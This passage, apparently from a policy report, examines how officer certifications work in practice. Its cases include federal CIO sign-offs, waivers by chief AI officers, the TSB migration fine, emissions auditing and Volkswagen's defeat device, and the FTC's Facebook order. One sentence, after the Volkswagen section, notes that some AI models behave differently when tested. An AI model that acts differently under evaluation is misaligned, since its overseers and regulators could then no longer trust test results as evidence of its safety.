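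The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act requires an agency's chief information officer to certify that its IT investments make adequate use of incremental development. Incremental development means delivering software in small working parts rather than all at once after several years, so that the agency can spot a failing project sooner. The Office of Management and Budget defined "adequate" as giving users new or improved functions at least every six months.

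For the 2017 budget, the certificate was one question on each major investment's form, and the agency answered it with yes, no or not applicable. OMB published the answers on a website called the IT Dashboard. Readers couldn't tell from a yes what the CIO had checked, because OMB let each agency design its own process.

GAO's *Information Technology Reform* (2017) examined the answers for 166 major software investments at 21 agencies. CIOs had certified 103 of them, or 62%.

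| Answer | Investments | What GAO learned about them |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 103 | GAO counted these but did not test whether they delivered on time |
| No | 11 | Officials gave various reasons, such as complex legal requirements |
| Not applicable | 19 | 18 of these answers were wrong, because the investment included software development |
| No answer | 33 | 10 were data-entry errors at two agencies, and the Defense Department said it did not have to report the other 23 |

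At least 28 of the 63 entries without a yes were therefore mistakes. Treasury officials told GAO that their CIO had certified all of the department's investments, but the website showed a yes for only three out of ten because staff had not selected the right answer on the other forms.

Nobody knows how many of the 103 certificates were true. GAO had earlier reviewed seven agencies and found that the website's on-time delivery figures for five of them were wrong by at least 10 percentage points.

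Only four of the 24 agencies covered by the law had a clear policy that explained the CIO's role, how to document the certification and what counted as incremental development. Those four certified 20 of their 36 investments, or 56%. Ten other agencies, none with a clear policy, certified all 33 of their investments. This is weak evidence, since several of the ten had only one or two investments and GAO judged the policies a year after the certifications. But the pattern is what I'd expect if a written procedure makes a CIO more likely to refuse to certify.

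State Department officials said updating their policies had not seemed a priority until Congress carried out its own evaluation in 2016. National Science Foundation officials believed that policies are generally needed only to correct something that isn't working.

Even so, the process seems to have had some value. Officials at 21 agencies said it helped them oversee their investments, and 13 agencies used it to find projects that could make better use of incremental development. These are the agencies' own accounts, and GAO did not measure whether agencies delivered software sooner.

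GAO made 19 recommendations and had closed 18 of them as implemented by December 2025. The Department of Agriculture, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Veterans Affairs took until 2021 or 2022 to implement theirs. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring, still had not finished. Since 16 of the recommendations were for a written policy, closing them does not show that the certificates became more accurate.

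Some of the new policies also moved the decision away from the CIO. At the housing department, a subcommittee now certifies projects on the CIO's behalf. At the Justice Department, a business manager validates statements signed by the CIOs of the department's component agencies. OMB staff accept delegation as long as the CIO remains responsible. The people who certify in the CIO's place may know a project better but have less power to stop it.

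There is better evidence about how accurately CIOs report on risk. They also rate each major investment on the IT Dashboard, and for GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016) the auditors made their own assessments of 95 investments. A column in MeriTalk gives the breakdown:

| | Green (low risk) | Yellow | Red (high risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIOs' ratings | 61 | 22 | 12 |
| GAO's assessments | 15 | 44 | 36 |

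GAO agreed with the CIO's risk rating in 22 cases, saw more risk in 60 and saw less in 13. The differences could have causes other than deliberate optimism. CIOs had not updated 40 of the ratings during the month GAO examined, and seven agencies' rating methods did not focus on their projects' current risks. Risk ratings are also partly a matter of judgement, so GAO will have made some mistakes too. Still, officers who rate their own agency's projects have little reason to report bad news quickly. According to the same column, the Dashboard had listed HealthCare.gov, the health-insurance website that broke down at its launch in 2013, as a healthy investment.

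### What a chief AI officer may waive

In April 2025 OMB set out a similar role for the officials who lead agencies' use of artificial intelligence. Its memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. This is mainly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Among other things, agencies must test it before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal.

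An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these safeguards for a particular system. The officer must first conclude in writing, from a risk assessment of that system, that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". After granting a waiver, the officer must:

- report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days
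- certify every year that it is still valid
- reassess it if the system or its use changes significantly

The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver, or state publicly that it has none. The chief AI officer may not delegate the decision, so this rule is stricter than the one for software projects. But the officer can also exempt a small, short pilot from the safeguards by certifying that it may go ahead.

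Before an agency puts a high-impact system into full use, someone must sign a separate acceptance of the risk. An agency employee who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. The signer receives the reviewer's comments before deciding, so an official who ignores a warning will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about it.

The chief AI officer's independence is more doubtful. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk says these officers should "serve as change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". So an officer whose job is to promote AI also decides when the agency can skip the safeguards. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) adds that some of these officers hold the post only on an acting basis or combine it with an unrelated job.

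Agencies have published much more about their AI systems than about their waivers. They reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, 445 of these are high-impact, and for each safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies gave no information. An agency that left an entry blank may still have the safeguard in place.

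OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) directs agencies to report information on waivers, but nobody appears to have published a total. When Langevin compared four agencies in March 2026, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had any waivers, while the Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders expected to have none. The National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

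Waivers may be rare because an agency can avoid the safeguards more easily by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. For the kinds of system that OMB presumes to be high-impact, an official can do this by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. The agency must publish a summary, but nobody has to certify the decision again each year.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, some had reclassified systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. FedScoop also reported that several agencies changed their public inventories around the same time, in some cases removing the high-impact label. Some of the removals may have been correct, but the timing is suspicious.

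In August OPM advised that some uses of AI in hiring, such as helping to evaluate applicants, probably fall outside the high-impact category (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)). In October Homeland Security went further with a new policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, even a ban on a particular use. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that experts are alarmed. OMB's memo allows waivers only from the safeguards for high-impact AI.

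### The TSB migration

TSB separated from Lloyds, a larger British bank, in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. In March 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell offered to buy TSB. Sabadell expected to save money by moving TSB's 5.2 million customers onto a version of its own banking platform, which its IT subsidiary SABIS would build and run.

Carlos Abarca, the chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, began designing the move in July 2015. That October TSB hired him as its CIO, and he became responsible for overseeing SABIS. The following account comes from the *Final Notice* (2023) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks.

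TSB first planned to switch systems in November 2017 but fell behind, and Abarca played a key part in the decision to postpone. The new schedule slipped as well. In January 2018 the bank's risk staff warned that switching in April would depart from three of the principles the bank had adopted to limit risk. TSB had already moved a few services to the new platform, including cash machines and the mobile app, and these kept having problems, some because of defects that testing had missed.

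SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work. On 4 April 2018 SABIS asked the four it considered critical to confirm they were ready, and three replied within a day. On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca, admitting that a few tests were unfinished but saying "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". The fourth subcontractor replied on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give Lloyds notice, which would end TSB's fallback. All but one of these assurances mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

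Each senior executive had to sign what TSB called an attestation that their department was ready. The attestations were identical except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. On 17 April he wrote that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it "will have performed its obligations" by the time of the switch. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

The letter from SABIS was 12 days old by then, and Abarca had not asked for an update. The main memo to the board was 972 pages long, but neither it nor the other board papers included the letter. So the directors could not see that SABIS had given Abarca a forecast, based partly on other companies' forecasts.

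TSB switched systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The customer data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. Going back to Lloyds's platform was practically impossible. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. The bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

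In December 2022, two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, the Bank of England announced. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, imposed £29.75 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority imposed £18.9 million (Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023)).

The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca four months later, almost exactly five years after the failure. It calculated the amount from his income in the year before the switch:

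**£777,357 × 15% = £116,600, less 30% for settling early = £81,620**

This is about five and a half weeks' pay. The regulator found no evidence that he had profited from the breach and saw no need to increase the fine as a deterrent.

### Why the regulator fined him

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which took effect in March 2016, a senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the part of the business it covers follows the rules. Abarca's statement clearly made him responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

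The Prudential Regulation Authority gave three main reasons for finding his steps inadequate. He had relied on a letter that partly stated expectations about the future rather than facts about completed work. He had not checked whether SABIS had questioned its subcontractors' assurances. He had also not made sure that TSB reassessed SABIS after the first services had problems. The regulator rejected the defence that the subcontractors' contracts met its rules, because a contract does not show that anyone is supervising the work.

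The regulator did not find that Abarca had lied or been reckless, and it accepted that he had believed TSB would not switch until it was ready. His belief did not protect him, because he had to act reasonably as well as honestly. The regulator only had to show what a competent CIO would have asked, whereas prosecutors in the Scrushy case had to prove what an executive knew.

The law firm Macfarlanes reads the decision as a finding that he should not have assured the board in the way he did (Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*). But the rule he broke concerned his supervision of SABIS, so he could presumably have been liable even if he had signed nothing. The attestation mattered mostly as evidence of how little basis he had for his confidence.

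It is also unclear how much a better attestation would have helped. The technical causes were mainly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. Asking harder questions in April would not have fixed those faults, but it might have persuaded the board to wait.

### Knowledge, authority and independence

In some respects Abarca was well placed to sign. He had run SABIS, the supplier, knew the platform and had already helped to postpone the switch once. But he could not tell from that experience whether the 85 subcontractors were ready. TSB's board was told in an October 2017 risk report that the bank still could not understand its exposure to SABIS's services, including those of the subcontractors.

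Abarca also lacked independence. He had helped to propose the project, and he was vouching for SABIS, a company he used to run that belonged to the same group as TSB. The Prudential Regulation Authority blamed the bank's failings on "undue reliance" on SABIS as a member of that group. It did not list Abarca's old job among its reasons for fining him, but someone who had never worked at SABIS would probably have found it easier to demand proof.

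Adding the chief executive's signature, as New York does for cybersecurity, would not solve this problem if the chief executive wants the launch too. A more independent signer, such as the head of internal audit, has less reason to want a launch but usually knows less about the technology and can't stop the launch alone.

It seems better to leave the signature with an officer who has knowledge and authority, and to have someone independent examine the same evidence. TSB's risk staff and internal auditors both gave the board opinions on the switch, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports, but the board relied on Abarca for the claim that SABIS was ready. OMB's rule for high-impact AI is better designed in this respect, because the reviewer's comments must reach the person who signs. However, the reviewer works for the same agency, and the signer can disregard the comments.

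Dana Reyes, who holds the post named in SB 1047 for signing the compliance statement, is in much the same position as Abarca. Suppose Northfield hires an outside laboratory to run its biological-weapons tests. Ten days before the release, the laboratory writes that it has two tests left and expects no concerns. Reyes could truthfully certify that the laboratory has confirmed the model is ready and that she is satisfied with this confirmation.

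A law could prevent this by requiring Reyes to list which tests the laboratory has finished, with dates and results, and which it has not, and to attach the laboratory's letter. The board or a regulator could then see that two results were missing, even if she was so eager to launch that she didn't mention it.

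## Emissions reports, from power plants to AI data centres

Outsiders could not easily check whether TSB's suppliers were ready, but they can measure the pollution that leaves a plant. Researchers have compared reported emissions with readings from chimneys, aircraft and satellites, so there is better evidence about the accuracy of emissions reports than of reports in finance or cybersecurity. This evidence suggests that accuracy depends more on who does the measuring than on who signs. AI companies are starting to face similar reporting duties because their data centres use so much electricity, but most of the new laws and bills do not require an officer to sign.

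### Who signs for a plant's emissions

In the US, a large source of air pollution such as a refinery needs an operating permit, and a "responsible official" must sign the paperwork. At a corporation, this official is usually the president, a vice-president in charge of a main part of the business, or the manager of a large plant. According to eCFR's *Permit applications*, the official must certify that each document is "true, accurate, and complete", based on "information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry".

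The official also certifies at least once a year whether the plant complies with every rule that applies to it. If the plant is breaking a rule when its operator applies for a permit, the operator can admit this, but must then give a schedule for fixing the problem and file certified progress reports at least every six months. The acknowledgement of noncompliance in New York's cybersecurity rule is similar, but the air rule is older, dating from 1992.

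Large emitters also report their greenhouse gas emissions each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each facility has one "designated representative", who signs the certificate set out in eCFR's *Authorization and responsibilities of the designated representative*. The representative certifies "under penalty of law" that they have "personally examined" the report and questioned the people mainly responsible for the data, and vouches for the report to the best of their "knowledge and belief". Under the Clean Air Act, a person who knowingly makes a false statement in such a report can go to prison for up to two years.

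This certificate requires more work than most of the others so far, but the rule puts few limits on who can sign it. The owners and operators choose the representative by agreement, and the representative need not hold any particular job. The representative can legally bind them but may have no say over the plant's budget. The representative can also authorise an agent to submit reports electronically, and those reports count as certified and signed by the representative. The record can therefore show that a representative "personally examined" a report that only the agent read.

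### Instruments in the chimney

The Acid Rain Program, which began limiting sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1995, also has designated representatives, but it depends much less on what they know. Instruments in the chimney measure the gases continuously, and the plant reports the results for every hour of the year. At a plant in both programmes, the same person has to sign the acid rain and greenhouse gas reports, so any difference in reliability between the two reports comes mainly from the measurements.

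Each plant needs one tradable allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, so it could save money by under-reporting. The rules make this difficult by requiring staff to test the instruments daily with gas of a known concentration, and a testing team to compare them with separate equipment once or twice a year.

A plant could also under-report its emissions if an instrument was broken when emissions were highest. The rules therefore require substitute figures for the missing hours, and these become harsher as the gaps grow. If the instrument has worked more than 95% of the time and the gap is short, the plant reports the average of the hours before and after the gap. If the instrument has worked less than 80% of the time, the plant must report the highest concentration it could produce. This gives operators a good reason to keep the instruments running, whoever signs the report. A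 similar rule for AI might treat a missing evaluation result as a failure.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best experiment on false environmental reports took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required polluting plants to hire outside auditors since the 1990s. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. About half kept the old system. At the others, the researchers made four changes:

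- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers remeasured some of the same chimneys to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). When the engineers measured emissions, they found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors simply wrote down a number that would pass.

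Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

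The researchers made the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. It also did not vary who signed for the plant, so it did not directly test certification. But its results raise a concern about the audits in the FRONTIER Act, the federal AI bill discussed earlier. Despite the bill's rules on independence, the developer would still hire the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has much the same motive to please the client as auditors hired by plants in Gujarat. The government could remove that motive by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself.

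### Chinese power plants seen from space

Continuous monitoring does not guarantee honest reports either. In July 2014, China tightened its sulphur dioxide limits for existing coal power plants to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas in most of the country and 50 in populous, polluted "key regions". The plants already had instruments in their chimneys that sent readings to the government.

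*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these readings with sulphur dioxide measurements from a NASA satellite. The concentrations plants reported fell by about 14% after the deadline. The satellite data broadly agreed with the plants' reports where the limit was looser, but did not confirm the reported reductions in the key regions, where plants had to cut the most.

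One would expect this pattern if some plants that could not meet the limit altered or left out readings. The satellite data can't prove that any particular plant cheated, because each reading covers a wide area that may contain other sources. But poor instruments alone would not easily explain why the two sets of data disagree mainly where plants had the most to lose by reporting honestly. The American rules on testing instruments and filling gaps in the data are meant to prevent this kind of cheating, and a regulator that required the instruments without the tests would get much less benefit.

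### Methane and the limits of a correct calculation

Many greenhouse gas reports depend on arithmetic rather than instruments:

**emissions = amount of equipment or activity × assumed emissions for each unit**

Suppose a gas company has 1,000 valves and the rules assume that each leaks one tonne of methane a year, so the company reports 1,000 tonnes. If ten valves are broken and leak 200 tonnes each, the real total is 2,990 tonnes. The report still follows the rules, and a representative who did not know about the broken valves can sign it in good faith.

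Real leaks are often this uneven. In *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, Sherwin and colleagues (2024) used aircraft surveys of six American oil and gas regions. In 11 of 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused most of the emissions from wells. They estimated that about 3% of the gas produced in the six regions escaped, roughly three times the government's national estimate. The national estimate draws on companies' reports but is not simply their total, so the comparison can't show how many certified reports were wrong. It does show why honestly certifying a standard calculation is not enough to make a report accurate.

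A new formula can also change the reported figure even when the leaks stay the same. The Biden administration revised the methane rules in 2024, partly to capture large leaks that the old calculations missed. According to *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026), an industry consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies' reported methane would rise to between four and ten times its old level. Another consultant later expected a rise of about 16%. Under either forecast, the same representative could truthfully certify the old figure one year and the new figure the next.

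### The federal programme in doubt

Most of these representatives may no longer have reports to sign. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for 46 of its 47 source categories, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). More than 8,000 emitters and suppliers have filed reports. Most oil and gas companies would stop reporting until 2034, according to EPA's list of rule changes.

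EPA said the programme had no material effect on its core mission. EPA (2025) estimated that the change would save companies $303 million a year, including $256 million for the oil and gas industry. The average saving would be less than $38,000 a year per reporter, though oil and gas companies pay much more than the rest. Many of those companies nevertheless asked EPA to keep the programme, while lobbying privately to weaken the methane rules.

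EPA has not made a final decision. It moved the deadline for 2025 reports from March to October 2026, and environmental groups sued over the delay in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay* (2026). In October it postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, partly so that companies could benefit from any changes it makes before then (EPA (2026)). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond notes in *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* that some states may keep or expand their own programmes in the meantime. California's programme requires an accredited outside firm to verify many reports, whereas EPA mainly checks the data itself.

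### Volkswagen's tests

A regulator can measure emissions directly and still get the wrong answer if the company knows when the test is happening. Volkswagen sold more than 500,000 diesel cars in the US with software that detected the official laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

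Volkswagen needed EPA's approval to sell the cars, so it submitted signed applications stating that the cars met the standards. The applications had to describe any device that changed how the pollution controls worked, but Volkswagen left this software out. The test results could be accurate even though the statement that the cars complied was false.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by using portable instruments to measure what its cars emitted on ordinary roads. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Two employees were sentenced to prison in the US, one for 40 months and the other for seven years. Signing did not stop the fraud, but it made the case easier to prosecute because the company had put false statements in writing. An AI developer's test results could also be misleading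 without any intent to defraud, since some AI models behave differently when tested.

### What data centres and AI companies report

The federal greenhouse gas programme covers a facility that burns fuel and emits at least 25,000 tonnes a year. A data centre that runs on grid electricity usually falls outside it, because the emissions come from someone else's power plant. A data centre that generates its own power can easily be covered. A gas generator that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour reaches the threshold by running at about 7 megawatts all year. Data centres with many gas turbines may also need an air permit, in which case a responsible official already has to sign.

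Otherwise, companies mostly choose what to publish. Maksimov's *Information Is Power* notes that most of the largest operators report one figure for the whole company, so Amazon's figure could combine its data centres with its grocery stores and warehouses. A 2024 review of 13 major operators found that only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported data centres separately.

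Many operators also track power usage effectiveness, which is the total power a facility uses divided by the power that reaches its computers. This ratio can be a misleading measure of efficiency. Suppose the computers use 100 megawatts and cooling and other overheads use 20, for a ratio of 1.20. If the company adds idle servers that waste 30 megawatts and need another 3 for cooling, the ratio improves to 153 ÷ 130, or 1.18, and an officer could truthfully certify the improvement even though the facility wastes more power.

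California's SB 253, passed in 2023, is the broadest new reporting law. It applies to American companies with annual revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state, including the largest AI companies. The state set 10 August 2026 as the deadline for the first reports. Companies must report emissions from the fuel they burn and the electricity they buy. From 2027, they must also report the emissions of their suppliers and customers. An AI company that rents its computers from a cloud provider would normally count emissions from the electricity used to train a model as supplier emissions, for which estimates are roughest.

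The bills differ in who reports, what they report and whether anyone has to vouch for it. The table describes the bills as introduced.

| Law or bill | What companies report | Must someone sign or swear? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 253 (law) | Greenhouse gas emissions, yearly | The law does not require an officer to | An outside firm, though the state waived this for the first reports |
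| California AB 1577 | Data centres' energy, water and fuel use, monthly | No | It sets up no check |
| California AB 2619 | Data centres' expected and actual water use | The owner or operator, under penalty of perjury | It sets up no check |
| US Senate bill S. 4727 | Environmental effects of AI data centres above 50 megawatts, yearly | No | EPA would have enough detail to do so |

SB 253 requires an outside firm to check a company's emissions report. Until 2030, the firm need only say that it found no sign of a material error, and a fuller check begins that year. The company hires the firm itself, as plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors. The maximum penalty is $500,000 a year, which is at most 0.05% of a covered company's annual revenue.

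The *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Edward Markey introduced in June as S. 4727, would let EPA fine a company that still had not filed a report six months after the deadline. If a report was late, incomplete or wrong, EPA would only "seek corrective action", although the general federal law against false statements would still apply. A company that wanted to hide its emissions would therefore do better under the bill by filing an incomplete or wrong report than by filing none.

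Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) listed 17 proposals in 15 states by mid-March. AB 2619 was unusual in requiring operators to report under penalty of perjury, but it is not clear that they could know everything they would have to swear to. When renewing a business licence, an operator would report the water it used on site, which it can meter, and the water power plants used to generate its electricity, which it would have to estimate from someone else's data. Perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so an honest but poor estimate would carry little risk.

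Under AB 1577, California's Energy Commission would receive figures for each data centre but publish them only in anonymous totals. Local residents and former employees, who might notice that a centre's figure was wrong, would therefore never see it.

### A true figure that misleads

Suppose Northfield, the invented AI company, runs a data centre that uses 100 megawatts day and night. Over the year, it buys as much solar power as the data centre uses, and Dana Reyes signs a statement that Northfield "matched 100% of its electricity use with clean energy". For simplicity, assume that every day is the same, with 12 hours of sun.

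| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 1,200 MWh | 1,200 MWh | 2,400 MWh |
| Solar power bought | 2,400 MWh | 0 | 2,400 MWh |
| Grid emissions per MWh | 0.2 tonnes | 0.4 tonnes | |
| Use without solar power in the same hour | 0 | 1,200 MWh | 1,200 MWh |

The statement is true, and on an annual count Northfield's emissions from electricity are zero. But at night the data centre runs on the grid, where gas and coal plants do more of the work. An hourly count is:

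**emissions = sum over all hours of (electricity used − clean power bought for that hour, but never less than zero) × grid emissions per MWh in that hour**

This gives 1,200 × 0.4 = 480 tonnes a day, or about 175,000 tonnes a year.

Northfield could reasonably object that the hourly count ignores the 1,200 MWh of spare solar power it sends to other users during the day. If this power replaces average daytime electricity, it avoids 240 tonnes, which leaves a net figure of 240 tonnes a day, or about 88,000 a year. A critic could reply that the solar farm would have existed without Northfield's contract. In that case the purchase avoided nothing, and all 2,400 MWh count at the grid's emissions rate, for a total of 720 tonnes a day, or about 263,000 a year.

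So Reyes could sign for zero, 88,000, 175,000 or 263,000 tonnes even if every meter reading were correct. Asking her to inquire more carefully or raising the penalty would not help, because the disagreement is about what to count. Her signature can't mean much until the law specifies which emissions to include.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that SB 253 requires companies to follow, partly solves this by requiring two figures, one that counts clean-energy purchases and one based on the local grid's average emissions rate. Northfield would have to report both zero and 263,000 tonnes, though it would probably advertise only the first figure. In 2025 the organisation behind the standard proposed hourly matching for the figure that counts purchases. AB 1577 would require companies to list the clean power that directly supplies a data centre separately from credits they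 buy elsewhere, but its monthly totals would still hide differences between noon and midnight.

Colorado's SB 26-102, as introduced, went further. From 2031, large new data centres would have to match all their electricity use with renewable power over the year and also meet an hourly target, which the state's utility regulator would set at the highest level it found feasible. Northfield would pass the annual test but match only 50% of its use by the hour. A utility could not supply a data centre that missed the hourly target, a much stronger threat than a fine. The matching claim would also be fairly easy to check, because the utility's meter records the data centre's use and the solar farm's meter records its output.

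## Facebook's chief executive certifying privacy compliance

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, made Mark Zuckerberg personally certify Facebook's privacy compliance. He had to vouch mainly for the company's procedures, because no instrument can measure whether a social network respects its users' privacy the way a meter measures a data centre's electricity use. An outside assessor later found gaps in those procedures, and the FTC and the company, now called Meta, have been in dispute over the consequences since 2023.

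### The 2012 order

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users, for example by making public the friends lists that some had set to private. Facebook settled under a 2012 order that barred it from misrepresenting how it protected personal data. The order also required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor review the programme every two years.

In March 2018 journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The FTC investigated for more than a year and alleged that Facebook had broken the order in several ways. In 2014 the company announced that apps could no longer collect data about their users' friends. But developers already on the platform kept this access for at least another year, and some favoured ones into 2018. According to the *Dissenting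 Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), internal documents showed that Facebook let apps collect excessive data if they spent enough on advertising, and cut off apps that spent less.

PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing the privacy programme while all this happened, but its outside assessments did not prevent it. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and because it settled again, no court ruled on whether it had broken the order.

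### The penalty and the five channels

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion civil penalty. The three commissioners who approved the settlement estimated that this was about 23% of the company's 2018 profit, or roughly 12 weeks' worth (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019, *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips*). They also described five "channels of compliance" in the new order, which lasts 20 years.

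| Who | What they do | What they go on |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Certifies compliance every quarter and every year | His own knowledge, sub-certifications from staff, and summaries of privacy risks and incidents |
| Compliance officers | Sign too, and write a quarterly report on privacy reviews | Their own knowledge, sub-certifications, and serious issues from the full reports |
| Outside assessor | Examines the programme every two years and reports any gaps to the FTC | Documents, interviews and its own tests |
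| Board privacy committee | Meets at least four times a year | Briefings from management and the assessor |
| FTC | Can demand documents and testimony | All of the above, if it asks |

The majority argued that if one channel failed, another would catch the problem. Suppose each has a 60% chance of catching a given problem. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 1% (0.4^5). But Zuckerberg, the compliance officers and the committee all depend heavily on what staff tell them. Unless the FTC is running its own investigation, the evidence effectively comes from only two sources, the staff and the assessor. The chance that both miss the problem is 16% (0.4^2).

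The order protects the compliance officers well. Only a majority of the privacy committee can remove them, so Zuckerberg can't himself replace one who refuses to sign. Removing a committee member for a good-faith decision takes two-thirds of the shareholder vote, and Zuckerberg controlled a little under 60%. Chopra objected that Zuckerberg could still use those votes to choose the directors who nominate the committee, or decline to re-elect its members. The protection is therefore weaker at board elections than during a dispute.

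### What Zuckerberg certifies

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires Facebook to certify each quarter that it has a privacy programme that "complies in all material respects" with the order's requirements, and that it "is not aware of any material noncompliance" that it has not corrected or disclosed to the FTC. Each year, the company must certify the same two things about the order as a whole.

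The first statement has no knowledge qualifier, and the second is limited to what the company, not Zuckerberg himself, is aware of. If a manager knows of a serious breach and nobody has told Zuckerberg, that statement is arguably false even though he believes it.

The order requires much less inquiry from signers than greenhouse gas reporting does. Signers "shall rely, and be entitled to rely, solely on" a short list of sources. Zuckerberg may read just the summary of the quarterly privacy report, whereas the representative who signs a plant's greenhouse gas report must certify that they personally examined the whole report. The assessor's findings are not on the list, although they would presumably count as personal knowledge once he had read them.

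Facebook must swear to some of its other filings under penalty of perjury, but not to these certificates, and the order sets no separate penalty for a false certificate. Simons and colleagues said that signers would face civil and criminal penalties, and cited the general federal law against false statements. That law applies only to someone who knowingly and wilfully lies, so a careless signer is unlikely to be punished under it.

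Facebook's chief executive can truthfully certify compliance even if the company's products do a great deal of harm to privacy. Before launching a product that poses a material privacy risk, Facebook must write down what data it will collect, what the risks are, which safeguards it will use, and which it rejected and why. Chopra gave the example of Facebook's plan to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. The order did not forbid the integration or require users to consent to it. He compared this approach to ordering carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide for themselves whether to install them.

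He also pointed out that a finance chief certifies accounts against a known accounting standard, while nothing defines an effective privacy programme. This seems right, and it is a serious weakness because two signers could review the same programme and honestly disagree about whether it complies.

Chopra went too far when he said that Zuckerberg certifies only that the company has ticked procedural boxes. The programme must include safeguards that control the material risks, and the assessor has to judge whether they work. The annual certificate also covers several specific bans. For instance, Facebook may not advertise using phone numbers that it obtained from users before the order solely to secure their accounts. Like SolarWinds' claims about passwords, this ban is specific enough to check against the company's systems.

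Dana Reyes would be in a similar position if she certified that Northfield reviews every model for severe risks before release. Her certificate could be true even if a model was dangerous, as long as Northfield had documented the danger before releasing it.

### The gaps the assessor found

In May 2023 the FTC ordered Meta to show cause why the agency should not tighten the order. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023) traces many of the allegations to the first report by the new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti. The FTC said the most serious deficiencies, and the large number of gaps, presented "substantial risks to the public". Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023) notes that the FTC redacted so much of the public version that readers can't tell what the gaps were.

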